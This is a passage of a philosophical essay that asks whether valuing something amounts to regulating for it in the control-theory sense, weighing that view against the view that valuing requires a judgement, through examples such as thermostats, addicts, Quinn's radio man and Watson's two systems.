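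In one study, New York taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. A driver who only wanted money should work longer on such days. Going home early fits a set point for the day's earnings, although a busy day may also tire a driver sooner.

Juechems and colleagues tested the idea more directly by having people stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. At each step, people chose between offers of different numbers of each animal, and their pay depended on how many they had of whichever animal was scarcer. Their choices depended about equally on the size of the offers and on the imbalance in the zoo. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals, and activity in a neighbouring region tracked the imbalance itself.

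The theory predicts these signals, but the game also paid people for balance. Someone with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units, so anyone who wanted the money would value one more lion above three more elephants. Juechems and Summerfield accept that this limits what the study shows. A better test would pay people the same for any mixture of animals and give some of them a balanced zoo as a goal.

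Juechems and Summerfield also accept that people do some things simply because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when they are full. A larger difficulty for their account is explaining where goals come from. If the student chose law because it would be rewarding, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. She may already have wanted a secure income, but then that goal also needs explaining. They suggest that social influence plays a part and that the choice is partly arbitrary, but admit that "we do not know how goals are computed".

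### Is the result an evaluation?

A system's drive can fall without the system evaluating anything. Keramati and Gutkin respond to doubts about bodily set points by noting that one can write an energy function for a system that merely settles, and treat the function's lowest point as the set point. The same can be done for a marble in a bowl, whose energy can rise with the square of its distance from the centre, like the drive in the table. If a fall in drive were enough for reward, the marble would be rewarded whenever it rolled downhill.

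Unlike the marble, a learning agent uses the reward. It can compare a meal with a drink on one scale, remember which action turned out better, and choose differently next time. Learning adds a second error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected, and the agent adjusts its expectation until the two agree. This resembles Carver and Scheier's account, in which feelings depend on progress relative to an expected rate. But the agent tries to get as much reward as it can rather than hold it at a reference value, so the reward ranks its options and is more than a second regulated quantity.

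The ranking covers less than we usually mean by good and bad. An animal that starts 5 units short and eats its fill gets a total reward of 25. One that starts at its set point and stays there gets a total reward of zero, although by the theory's measure it is never worse off than the first. Reward measures improvement from the agent's starting state, so the drive is a better measure of how well the agent is doing.

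Both measures also treat the set point as given, as perceptual control theory does with inherited reference levels. If an illness lowered an animal's set point for body weight below what it needs to survive, losing weight would count as a reward until the animal died.

The law student's case is similar. Given that she wants to be a lawyer, the distance to her goal can show that revision is better than a party. If she begins to doubt whether she should become one, that distance can't settle the question. She could compare law with her other goals, but then the same question arises about those goals.

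### Is pleasure a report or a command?

An agent that computes rewards might still evaluate things if the reward were what we feel as pleasure. Philosophers call the pleasant or unpleasant character of an experience its "valence", and they disagree about what valence is. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, argues that pleasure represents something as good and displeasure as bad, and that this doesn't require having the concept of goodness. He compares it to seeing that one flock of birds is larger than another without counting or having a word for "more".

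The goodness Carruthers has in mind is adaptive value, roughly what has helped organisms survive and reproduce. His main argument is that pleasure guides choice and learning successfully because it carries information about adaptive value. If a man enjoys an apple more than he expected, the difference is an error signal that raises the value his brain stores for apples. Carruthers thinks we can describe this whole process in terms of estimates of value, without mentioning commands.

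In *Loopy Regulations* (2019), Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward think that an unpleasant experience commands less of itself and a pleasant one commands more. They give the example of Zoe, who sprains her ankle and takes a painkiller, knowing that it will not repair the ankle. If her pain only represented the damage as bad, it would give her a reason to treat the damage but would not explain why she took the pill. Her action makes sense if the pain commands less of itself.

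In another of Barlassina and Hayward's examples, someone bites into a very hot chilli and gulps down milk, knowing that the chilli has done no damage. They argue that this knowledge should cancel a report of damage but cannot contradict a command. They also point to misery about nothing in particular, where the feeling seems to have nothing to represent as bad.

Carruthers has a fair answer to the last case. Someone who looks at a blue sky and feels nothing may find that lack of feeling bad in itself, so a feeling can have the person's own state as its object. In the same way, Zoe's pain could seem bad to her, apart from the state of her ankle. Carruthers also offers a counterexample to the command view. People often cannot help looking at a gruesome accident. If their horror were a command to reduce that horror, they should look away. Looking makes more sense if the horror represents the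 accident as bad, because it is useful to pay attention to such things. A defender of the command view could reply that curiosity makes people look despite the command.

The command theory fits the error signal in a control loop better. A thermostat has an error of 3 degrees when the room is at 17 and the dial is at 20, and also when the room is at 12 and the dial is at 15. The error alone therefore carries little information about the room, but in a proportional thermostat it determines how much heat the heater supplies. Martínez and Barlassina (2026) make a similar argument about feelings in *The informational profile of valence*. They hold that pleasant and unpleasant states are much more informative about behaviour than about the world, and that this makes their content a command.

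An error causes an action that reduces the error, just as Zoe's pain leads her to do something that ends the pain. Her painkiller works like the lamp beside the thermostat's sensor, which changes the reading without correcting the room's temperature. Pleasure fits this model less well. If pleasure led people to seek more of it, that would be positive feedback, and something else would have to stop a man who enjoys a brownie from eating brownies indefinitely.

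The reward in Keramati and Gutkin's model, however, fits Carruthers's theory better than the command theory. The agent uses the reward to learn and choose, not to drive its muscles directly. The reward is also an estimate, so it can be wrong, as when saccharin tastes like food, whereas a command can be foolish or harmful but not inaccurate.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, a piece about his 2025 book, Carruthers makes a related distinction between two parts of a desire, a representation of value and an automatic urge to act. Only the representation can be correct or incorrect, while the urge serves to change the world. On this view, an error signal is more like the urge than like the pleasure that represents value.

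Neither theory makes a feeling into an evaluative judgement. Barlassina and Hayward say they are explaining why some experiences feel bad, and they leave it to ethics whether those experiences are bad. Carruthers comes closer, because he thinks feelings lead us to judge things good or bad. But adaptive value is a narrow kind of goodness. A woman may take great pleasure in looking after an elderly neighbour who is unrelated to her and can do nothing for her in return. Even if her pleasure exaggerates the adaptive value of her visits, she may still be right to think them good.

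### Hunger without a shortage

The philosopher Mohan Matthen argues in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023) that hunger is simply a desire to eat. He rejects identifying it with a bodily error signal, though it seems the easiest feeling to identify that way. Hunger helps regulate the body's energy, but it is not a desire to regulate energy. A hungry dog can want what is in its bowl without knowing anything about its energy reserves.

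Hunger also comes and goes without matching any single shortage. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when they smell something delicious, and when they believe they ate less than usual at their last meal, even if they didn't. Some drugs for diabetes and psychosis cause real hunger in people whose bodies don't need food.

According to Matthen, no single fact about the body corresponds to hunger, because hunger carries out a whole strategy for eating. Food takes hours to digest, so an animal that ate until its energy stores recovered would eat far too much, just as a heating system with a slow radiator overshoots its setting. An animal that waited for a shortage before looking for food might find none. An animal does better to eat at regular times, take rich food when it is available, and stop before the energy from the food arrives.

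This does not refute Keramati and Gutkin, whose agent can also learn to act before a shortage. But it shows that even if the body computes a distance from a set point, the person may feel and want something else. For example, a hungry man sitting down to dinner would probably still want the dinner if a doctor offered to correct his energy balance through a tube while he slept.

Matthen's account also challenges the idea that hunger commands less of itself. He imagines someone with an eating disorder who knows that no amount of food will ever stop the hunger. The hunger still gives this person a reason to eat, although eating will not reduce it.

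On Matthen's account, hunger is not an evaluation either. It moves people to eat, but it is not an assessment of what makes eating desirable. He does think it gives them a reason to eat, which other reasons can outweigh, as when a hungry professor puts off lunch to examine a doctoral student. Someone keeping a religious fast may be hungry all day while judging that it would be better not to eat.

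## Is valuing something just regulating for it?

On Ralph Barton Perry's theory, a thing is valuable when it is the object of any interest, good or bad. A hungry man keeping a religious fast wants both to eat and to keep the fast, so the food and the fast both have value, simply because he takes an interest in each. Perry, whose 1917 examples of purpose had included the thermostat, restated the theory in *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, the opening chapter of his *Realms of Value* (1954). He defined an interest as "a train of events determined by expectation of its outcome". Peace, for example, is the object of an interest when people do something because they expect it to bring peace or to prevent it.

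Perry complained that the verb "to value" has two meanings. It can mean caring about a thing, which gives it value, or judging that it has value. In a later chapter, *The Object of Interest*, he points out that a statistician can judge bread to be good for starving people without feeling hungry or even sympathetic. A starving man can presumably want the bread without judging it to be good. He only has to recognise it as bread, just as a man who loves his mother has to believe that someone is his mother.

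Defining "valuable" as "the object of an interest" provides an argument for the regulation view. Under this definition, the judgement that bread is valuable reports an interest somebody already has, so the interest can't consist in the judgement. Defenders of the judgement view will reject the definition because they think calling bread good means more than that somebody wants it.

Interests, as Perry describes them, resemble control loops. *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* distinguishes a tendency to reach an equilibrium, as when an ordinary clock runs down, from a tendency to maintain one, as a self-winding clock would by restoring the tension in its spring. But Perry reserved the word "purpose" for action that depends on what the agent expects, and a simple thermostat responds only to the present temperature. A thermostat that allows for heat still on its way comes closer. Perry also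 required an interest to be for or against the expected event, since the same rumour can lead one person to hasten an event and another to prevent it. A controller's corrections also have a direction, so Perry's conditions rule out simple thermostats but do not clearly rule out anticipatory ones.

On this theory, an addict's craving gives the drug value. Perry accepted that, and added that the craving can itself be bad from the standpoint of the addict's other interests, such as health, and that these interests may override it.

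Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that satisfying a craving may be worth little to a person. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that will give you, every morning, a strong desire for another injection. The desire hurts only if it goes unmet for an hour, the injection is neither pleasant nor painful, and you will always have enough of the drug. In control theory's terms, the drug gives you a new control loop, with an error every morning and an easy way to remove it. It is hard to believe this would improve your life. Raibley makes a similar point about road rage and compulsive hand-washing, in which people intensely want things that have little to do with what they care about.

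### Values that fit together

DeYoung and Tiberius (2022) address such cases in *Value Fulfillment from a Cybernetic Perspective* by treating values as the goals of a cybernetic system, and well-being as the fulfilment of values that fit together. Their theory combines DeYoung's cybernetic account of personality with the philosopher Valerie Tiberius's theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfils her values. They add a requirement of integration to bare regulation, which means that a value has to suit the person's emotions, motivation and thought, and must not conflict with her other values.

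Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, gives the example of a woman who values being a parent. She plans to spend time with her child, enjoys that time, and is disappointed when she misses the child's ballet recital. When she thinks about how her life is going, she considers how well she is doing as a parent. A passing urge for chocolate might briefly move her just as strongly, but it wouldn't have this place in her plans and her view of her life. Fabian (2023), in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius’ value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, connects the suitability of a person's values with psychological research on the self, including work on the gap between how people see themselves and how they want to be.

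Because Tiberius requires values to fit together, she can criticise some of them without appealing to an outside standard. A person with anorexia may value thinness above everything else, but this value competes with her health and even with staying alive, which she needs for the rest of what she values. In a more ordinary case, a man who values both his work and his family may get more fulfilment from doing moderately well at both than from giving one up, partly because he would probably do the other less well if he worked at it all the time.

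Tiberius's theory also departs from perceptual control theory, because she holds that people can believe they have fulfilled their values when they have not. Her theory therefore correctly implies that the father who is deceived into believing his daughter is safe has not fulfilled his values. DeYoung and Tiberius can treat his goal as a state of the world, whereas Powers could not without giving up the claim that people control only their perceptions.

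Some psychologists reject the idea that values are goals. In *Ecological Values Theory*, Hodges and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2022) locate values in the relationships that make up an ecosystem and the demands those relationships place on action, rather than in people or objects. Even if they are right, a person's attitude to a value could still consist of regulating for it.

### Toothache, and a life without goals

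Critics have argued that goal-based theories cannot explain why pain and nausea are bad, since these seem bad whatever a person is trying to achieve. Tiberius and DeYoung (2022), in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, answer by appealing to aversions. Someone with toothache has an aversion to the pain, so the pain frustrates her even if it doesn't interfere with her plans. We can think of this as a control loop whose reference value for pain is zero.

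A natural objection is that this gets the explanation backwards, since people seem to be averse to toothache because it feels bad. Barlassina and Hayward's theory of unpleasantness would help answer it. If a pain feels bad because it carries a command for less of that same pain, the aversion is part of what makes the pain unpleasant, and neither has to come first.

Depression is harder to explain. *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression* (2020) describes the difficulty for theories on which people are well off when they get what they want. People with clinical depression want almost nothing, but they get nearly all of what they do want. Suppose a woman has twenty goals and achieves twelve of them. She then becomes depressed and has only two goals, to stay in bed and to be left alone, and achieves both. The share she achieves has risen from 60 to 100 per cent. Counting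 the number of goals achieved seems more plausible, because that has fallen from twelve to two. But by that measure, Parfit's drug would improve her life by giving her one more goal to achieve every morning.

Tiberius and DeYoung discuss the extreme case of someone so depressed that she has no goals or desires, and argue that a theory informed by psychology can explain why her condition is bad. But in control theory, a person without reference values has no error. The reviewer of Tiberius's 2018 book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that someone who cares about nothing also doesn't care about being in that condition. Anyone who says her life is going badly is therefore judging it by something outside her own point of view, perhaps a basic emotional need to care about something.

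Cybernetic theorists have an answer that Tiberius's original theory lacked. They can say that a person is a system for pursuing goals, and that such a system has broken down if it has no goals. That is plausible, but it means judging the depressed woman's well-being by how such systems are supposed to work, rather than only by what she values.

### The pattern or the state behind it

Tiberius and Raibley both describe valuing as partly a matter of how a person tends to act and feel. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, holds that valuing something consists entirely in being disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern, which includes feelings and thoughts as well as outward behaviour. He describes a nineteen-year-old neighbour, "Ethan", who had an expensive new pickup truck and said he couldn't afford a four-year university. On this view, if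 Ethan generally lived that way, he valued the truck over his education, whatever was stored in his brain. Aliens with entirely different brains would also value things if they fitted the pattern closely enough.

The rival theory is that valuing is an inner state that causes the pattern. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) describes a case on which the two theories disagree. Barak used to work hard at his relationship with his partner Abby, share her joys and troubles, and give her needs special weight. He has become severely depressed and now does almost none of this, though he sincerely says that he still values the relationship. The dispositional theory implies that he no longer values it, but on the inner-state theory he may, because the state could have survived without its usual effects.

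A reference signal would be an inner state of this kind, since it helps to cause the pattern. But as Jahn and Beck define the theory, the state must also represent its object as valuable, either through something like a belief that the object has valuable features or through something like a desire that represents it as worth bringing about or maintaining. A reference signal is more like the desire. Nothing in the signal marks the level it sets as worth maintaining, though, so a defender of the regulation view would have to say that using a signal as a reference is what it means to represent something as worth maintaining.

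Control theory adds some detail to Barak's case, because a loop can fail in different places. Barak may no longer notice what Abby needs (a sensor failure), he may notice but lack the energy to respond (an output failure), or he may have lost the reference itself. On the inner-state theory, he still values the relationship unless he has lost the reference. If treatment restored his old attentiveness within a week, without his having to learn to care about Abby again, that would be some evidence that he had kept the reference.

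The regulation view can be combined with either theory, but each combination has a drawback. If valuing requires a reference signal, the woman in the café values honesty only if her brain contains a signal for it, which nobody has found. It would be strange to conclude that she might not value honesty after all. The dispositional theory avoids this problem, and it also allows for two descriptions of a person's reference to be equally good, as with the driver whose reference was either 50 metres or 1.8 seconds. But its explanation is shallower. If valuing the truck consists partly in spending money on it, "he values it" doesn't identify a separate cause of the spending. Jahn and Beck think the choice will depend partly on whether we want to use the concept of valuing to explain behaviour by its inner causes or to predict how people will act when it matters.

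### Is there anything left to explain?

The strongest argument for the regulation view is that regulation explains everything we would cite as evidence of valuing. Suppose Ruth values being close to her brother. When he moves abroad, she keeps in touch. When the phone line fails, she writes. She gives up some of her music to make time for him, and after a quarrel she is miserable until they make up. A control theorist can explain all of this with a loop that controls how close they are. The loop resists disturbances, switches to another means of contact when one fails, competes with other loops for her time, and produces an error when they drift apart. A separate attitude of valuing would explain nothing more, so we should conclude that her valuing is the regulation.

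Raibley's compulsive hand-washer is a problem for this argument, because he can show every one of these features.

| Feature | Ruth and her brother | The hand-washer |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | She keeps in touch after he moves abroad | He washes again each time he touches a door handle |
| Change of means | She writes when the phone line fails | He uses bottled water when the tap is off |
| Trade-offs | She gives up some of her music | He misses his train |
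| Distress at failure | She is miserable after a quarrel | He panics if someone stops him washing |

If he thinks the washing is pointless and wishes he could stop, it would be odd to say he values it. So the features in the table may be good evidence of valuing in most people, but they aren't enough to make an attitude count as valuing.

Regulation accounts well for persistence when a person can act, but people also value things they cannot affect, such as sunsets or the memory of a dead friend. A control theorist can say that such a person has a reference but no means of acting on it, like a thermostat connected to a broken boiler. That is possible, but since there is no regulation to observe, the evidence for the reference has to come from the person's feelings and words.

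Control theory is best at explaining why people change their means. But Ruth may also change her mind about what closeness is, deciding that the daily messages she used to exchange with her brother never amounted to it and that one frank conversation a month would. In a control loop, the sensor determines what counts as the controlled variable. Replacing the sensor changes the reading, but nothing in the loop implies that the old sensor was wrong, whereas Ruth thinks she misunderstood something she valued all along.

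For trade-offs, a small calculation shows what regulation can do. Suppose Ruth has 10 free hours a week and wants 8 for her brother and 6 for music. Let x be the hours she gives her brother, a the strength of the loop for closeness and b the strength of the loop for music. The closeness loop pushes x up by a(8 − x), and the music loop pushes it down by b(6 − (10 − x)), which is b(x − 4). The two balance when

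x = (8a + 4b)/(a + b)

If the loops are equally strong, her brother gets 6 hours and music gets 4. If the closeness loop is three times as strong, he gets 7 and music gets 3. The strength of a loop works rather like the importance of a value. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of blog essays on psychology, explains personality partly by how strong a person's different control systems are. Someone with a strong control system for status works hard to gain it, while someone with a weak one hardly notices it.

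But strength and importance can differ. Raibley describes a diner whose desire for the waiter to bring ketchup is, for the moment, unusually intense. A defender can answer that importance depends on strength over months and years. This explains the diner's case but not the hand-washer's, because his loop may have been the strongest in his life since he was a boy.

Regulation can also help explain when people feel distress. Carver and Scheier linked distress to slow progress toward a goal. DeYoung's *The neuromodulator of exploration* applies cybernetics to personality. It builds on a theory that anxiety is a response to psychological entropy, a measure of how uncertain things are for a person. Ruth's misery after a quarrel could involve both slow progress and uncertainty. These theories do not explain why an error should feel like anything, since a thermostat has errors and presumably feels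 nothing.

Suppose, too, that Ruth's brother dies and a doctor offers her a pill that would end her grief by removing her wish to be close to him. The pill would remove the error as completely as getting him back would, but she might well refuse it. Perry similarly wrote that love of peace is an interest in peace and not in the satisfaction of that love. A control theorist can explain the refusal, because the loop for closeness acts on closeness and not on its own error. But to explain why Ruth protects her reference, the theorist has to add a second loop that controls her attachment to her brother. As with the runner who set herself a harder target, such a loop is easy to add after seeing what the person does.

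Even if regulation explained all four features perfectly, it wouldn't follow that valuing something is just regulating for it. Ruth may have judged that being close to her brother was worth the trouble, and that judgement may have set the reference for the loop that now produces her letters and phone calls. However well the loop works, that doesn't show that the judgement is only another loop.

### If a thermostat regulates, does it value?

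The best-known objection to the regulation view is that thermostats regulate temperature but don't value anything. If valuing were just regulating, a thermostat set to 20 degrees would value a room temperature of 20 degrees. A defender can either accept that the thermostat has values in some minimal sense or explain what more valuing requires.

Accepting it is less absurd than it sounds if valuing comes in degrees. In *Motor-Affective Psychology*, another chapter of *Realms of Value*, Perry argues that nature usually has intermediate cases between any two levels of complexity, so a sharp line between reflex and purpose may not exist. The thermostat would then be at the bottom of a scale with Ruth near the top. But even if valuing develops gradually, the thermostat may not value anything, just as there is no daylight at midnight although night turns into day gradually.

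It is also unclear what the scale would measure. If it measured loop gain, a thermostat with a gain of 99 would value 20 degrees eleven times as much as one with a gain of 9, and a controller with integral action, which removes steady errors, would value it without limit. If it measured complexity, the defender would have to say which kind matters, and so would still have to answer the original question. The most serious problem concerns the link between values and well-being. If a thing is better off when its values are fulfilled, turning off the heating in an empty house makes the thermostat worse off. To avoid this conclusion, the defender has to say that the thermostat's values are not the kind that matter for well-being, which leaves the kind that does matter unexplained.

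Another reply is that a system has values only if it has a hierarchy of loops and can revise its own reference values. On this view, Ruth differs from a thermostat because she can change her own reference, for example by deciding to see less of her brother. But the landlord's computer and the thermostat formed a two-level hierarchy, and it revised one of its own references when the computer lowered the thermostat's setting to save fuel. It is no more plausible that the two together value a low fuel bill than that the thermostat alone values a warm room.

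The defender could require that the system be able to revise all its references, including the highest. If a fixed standard guides the revision, the system still has one reference it can't revise. If the changes are random, as in Powers's reorganisation, it is hard to see why they would turn regulation into valuing. If the system revises its highest references because it judges other ones to be better, the defender has adopted much of the judgement view. The requirement also excludes too much. A father may be unable to stop caring about his daughter, and we don't usually think he values her less for that.

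The most promising reply is that valuing a goal requires it to be integrated with feeling and thought, as DeYoung and Tiberius require of the values whose fulfilment makes a life go well. The thermostat, the landlord's computer and Ruth's kidneys have neither feeling nor thought. The hand-washer has both, but his thoughts oppose the washing. This reply gives plausible answers in all these cases without requiring a person to be able to revise everything she cares about.

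If the feeling and thought involved in valuing are themselves only regulation, an engineer could in principle build a machine with all the necessary loops, and a defender of the regulation view would have to accept that the machine had values. Some defenders would be happy to accept this. If feeling and thought are more than regulation, then so is valuing, and the regulation view is false as it stands.

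According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tiberius holds that valuing something includes judging it to be good in some way. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley, 2013) sets a slightly weaker condition. A person doesn't have to believe that the thing is objectively good, but she must be disposed to see her attitude to it as part of who she is and as justifying her actions. Even this condition requires much more than holding a variable steady.

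Requiring full integration would also exclude people with inner conflicts. A recovering alcoholic may crave a drink every evening and still value being sober. In a later handbook chapter, which University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* describes, Raibley and Tiberius treat the alignment of motivation, judgement and feeling as good for a person. Tiberius also allows that these can conflict in values that are not fully realised, so the alcoholic can value sobriety imperfectly.

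But if partial integration is enough, the defender has to say which parts matter most. The hand-washer is strongly motivated to wash but judges it pointless, and we say he doesn't value it. The alcoholic is strongly motivated to drink but judges sobriety worth having, and we say he does value sobriety. In both cases we give more weight to the judgement than to the motivation. But if Ethan said education mattered more to him than anything, but kept spending his money on the truck and never opened a book, we probably wouldn't believe he valued it.

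## Does valuing require a judgement that the thing is good?

In a 1993 essay, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not do it to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, quote him as saying that the state may explain why he turns on a particular radio, "but it does not make the act sensible".

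This man works well as a control system. He keeps the number of silent radios around him at zero, and if someone turns one off, he turns it back on. Smithies and Weiss add that his actions are not reflexes, since he will enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes someone has wired them with explosives. Yet he seems to have no reason to turn on a radio, not even a weak one. It would be odd to say that he values having the radios on.

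The radio man is a harder case for the regulation view than the thermostat or the compulsive hand-washer, because he is a person with ordinary beliefs and aims, and nothing in him opposes what he does. A defender of the view could make his regulation more complex, so that he carries spare batteries, plans his walks to pass electrical shops and gives up sleep. These changes would make him better at turning on radios without giving him a reason to do it.

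Quinn concluded that the man lacks the thought that turning on radios leads to something good or helps avoid something bad. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks a feeling instead. They argue that if he felt attracted to turning on radios for its own sake, he would have some reason to do it, even if he believed it had no value. They distinguish attraction from compulsion. Someone with an irresistible urge to vomit feels that he is about to vomit, but he is not attracted to doing it.

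Smithies and Weiss accept that, on their view, a man with a yen to drink a can of paint has a reason to drink it, though a much stronger reason not to. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) more cautiously holds that a desire that torments someone gives him a reason to get rid of it, and that a tranquilliser or a cold shower may do this as well as satisfying the desire would. If so, the yen gives the man no reason to favour the paint over the tranquilliser. Even so, Smithies and Weiss show that Quinn's example could have an explanation other than a missing judgement. The example therefore counts more clearly against the regulation view than for the judgement view.

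### Wanting a saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe had made a stronger claim in *Intention* (1957). She argued that we cannot understand someone as wanting a thing unless we know what he sees as desirable about it. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, but has no use for it and likes nothing about it, we do not know what he means. Bond, in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes her requirement that a man "should see what he wants under the aspect of some good". That good must also really be one of the many forms of good, though he may be wrong to think the thing has it. Someone who wants a useless medicine because he thinks it will cure him meets the requirement, because health is a real good.

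Anscombe asked "Why?" repeatedly to see where the answers end. The man at Aunt Mary's door rings the bell so that she will open it, and he wants her to open it because he enjoys her company. For a control theorist, the answers end with a reference that serves no further aim, whereas for Anscombe they end with something that makes the visit worthwhile. The radio man can say only that he pressed the switch so that the radio would be on.

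A control theorist might still explain his behaviour completely. Boswell discusses a similar case, a man named Dave who kneels because of unconscious beliefs and drives. A psychoanalyst could explain why Dave kneels, but Dave could not, and in that sense he does not kneel for a reason. Likewise, if a person knows nothing of a reference signal or sees no point in what it makes him do, citing the signal explains his behaviour without giving his reason for it.

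Anscombe's requirement may be too strong for wanting. People pop bubble wrap, and most would say only that they felt like it. The requirement is more plausible for valuing, since "She values it, but she sees nothing good in it" is much harder to understand than the same sentence with "wants" in place of "values."

### Wanting without valuing

Watson gives two examples of people who want what they do not value at all. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small amount that other considerations outweigh. In milder cases, people value what they want but want it more than they value it, as when someone stays up for one more episode although she thinks sleep would be worth more.

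To explain such cases, Watson distinguishes two systems in a person. The valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with his factual beliefs, lead to his judgement of what he should do, all things considered. The motivational system consists of whatever moves him to act. The two overlap a good deal, because valuing something includes wanting it in the right circumstances, but a person can also be moved by something he doesn't value. His values are the principles and ends that he would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. Watson notes that this is incompatible with Perry's theory that any object of interest has value, which implies that drowning the child had some value for as long as the urge lasted.

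Watson traces the disagreement to two views of reason. He attributes to Hume the view that people use reason to work out how to get what they already want, but cannot use it to determine what to want. In Plato's view, people also use reason to determine what is worth wanting, and this judgement can itself motivate them. A control loop fits Hume's view, since it works equally well with any reference value.

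*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Harry Frankfurt, 1971) describes an unwilling addict who hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always gives in. He does not value the drug, though his drug-taking may be excellent regulation. If his dealer goes to prison, he finds another, and if the price doubles, he sells his bicycle to pay for it.

Some addicts are like this. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between Compulsion and Choice*, write that addicts may relapse long after withdrawal is over, even while seeing the drug as nasty, damaging and worthless in every respect. The philosopher Owen Flanagan, in *What Is It Like to Be an Addict?*, recalls that he sincerely wanted not to use and told his family and mental health professionals so, but used again and again. Many addicts do see something good in their drug, such as relief or company,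 but the argument requires only that some do not.

### Is the addict's judgement a higher loop?

A defender of the regulation view can describe the unwilling addict as having two conflicting control loops. One controls the amount of the drug in his body. The other, at a higher level, controls how far he is living as a sober person. On this view, valuing sobriety means having this higher loop.

Two philosophical theories resemble this reply. Frankfurt holds that people, unlike other animals, have desires about their own desires. A second-order volition, in his terms, is a desire that a particular desire should move one to act. He illustrates it with three addicts who have the same physical addiction.

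| Addict | What he wants to do | Which desire he wants to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Take the drug, and also refrain | The desire to refrain |
| Wanton | Take the drug, and perhaps also refrain | He does not care |
| Willing | Take the drug | The desire to take it, which he would try to revive if it faded |

The other theory, from David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), is that valuing something is desiring to desire it. An addict may desire his high but wish that he didn't. He may also have no desire for an ordinary sober afternoon but desire to desire it, in which case he values the afternoon and not the high. In control theory's terms, he has a reference value for his own reference values.

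In Powers's hierarchy, higher loops set the references for lower ones, but this arrangement is hard to find in the addict. If his loop for sobriety set the reference for the drug, that reference would be zero and he would stop craving the drug. He still craves it, so the reference must come from somewhere else, and the two loops compete. Suppose the craving pushes him towards four doses a day and the loop for sobriety pushes him towards none. If the craving is three times as strong, he takes three doses a day.

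Suppose a man's parents taught him that alcohol is wicked. He now thinks wine with friends is one of the pleasures of life, but he still feels guilty when he drinks. His liking for wine pushes him towards four glasses a week and his guilt pushes him towards none. The liking is three times as strong as the guilt, so he drinks three. The arithmetic is the same as in the addict's case, except that this man values the drinking rather than the restraint.

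Calling one of the loops higher does not help. Watson mentions people whose upbringing has left them averse to divorce, although they see no justification for staying married. "Divorce is wicked" is a general principle, so Powers would place it above most everyday goals, but these people do not value what it protects. A defender could say that a person's values are the references that most of his other goals support. That gives the right answer for the wine drinker, but an addict might have chosen his friends, job and flat to suit the drug and still judge that it was not worth it.

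Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that second-order volitions are themselves only desires. Adding one to a conflict gives the person another competing desire, without explaining why that desire should represent the person's own position. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire needs support too. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and argued that a person can end it by identifying himself "decisively" with one of his desires, so that no further question arises. Watson answers that either this is arbitrary or Frankfurt is conceding that the commitment matters, rather than the order of the desire.

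Frankfurt notes that second-order volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that people may form them capriciously. He also describes a doctor who wants to crave a drug to understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. The doctor desires to desire the drug without valuing it, so Lewis's formula has to exclude cases where someone wants a desire only because it would be useful.

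A reference signal is therefore not an evaluation just because it is at a higher level. Watson holds that people usually begin by judging which course of action is most worth pursuing, not by asking which of their desires they would like to act on. The addict wants to act on his wish for sobriety because he thinks sobriety is better.

But Watson must then explain why a person's judgements represent where he stands when his desires do not. He answers that a person can disown some of his ends only from the standpoint of his other ends, so he cannot step back from all his values at once. That may be true, but a control theorist can similarly say that a system cannot use its references to revise all of them at once. A better answer is that a judgement can be right or wrong. If the addict judges that sobriety is better, he can wonder whether he is right, look for reasons and change his mind because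 of them. A reference can change too, but nothing in a control loop makes the new setting more accurate than the old one.

### Judging something good and not pursuing it

Michael Stocker's *Desiring the Bad* (1979) describes people who see what is good and do not seek it. Someone who is ill, tired, despairing or apathetic may lose interest in a thing while still thinking it just as worthwhile. Suppose a depressed woman believes that seeing her friends would be good for her and for them, and would tell anyone else in her position to go. She stays at home, and she is more miserable because she can see that going would be good but does not care.

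She still seems to judge it good to see her friends, since she can explain in detail why they matter and is distressed by her own indifference. Some people in her position will only be repeating what they used to think, and others may still want to go but lack the energy. Lack of energy does not explain every case, because a person in perfect health can judge something good and feel no motivation to pursue it. A man may believe that opera is a great art, and be able to tell a fine performance from a poor one, without ever wanting to hear another. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, distinguish theories on which desire is a state of being motivated from theories on which it is a positive evaluation, and note that a positive evaluation may occur without motivation.

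These cases refute the claim that judging a thing good is enough for valuing it. Watson came close to that claim in 1975, when he wrote that to think a thing good is at the same time to desire it. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he accepted that people can fail to value what they judge valuable. The judgement view is consistent with these cases because it says only that valuing requires an evaluation, and the opera critic can make one without valuing opera. A defender can add that valuing also requires a disposition to care and to act, which the radio man has and the critic lacks.

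### Does everything we want seem good?

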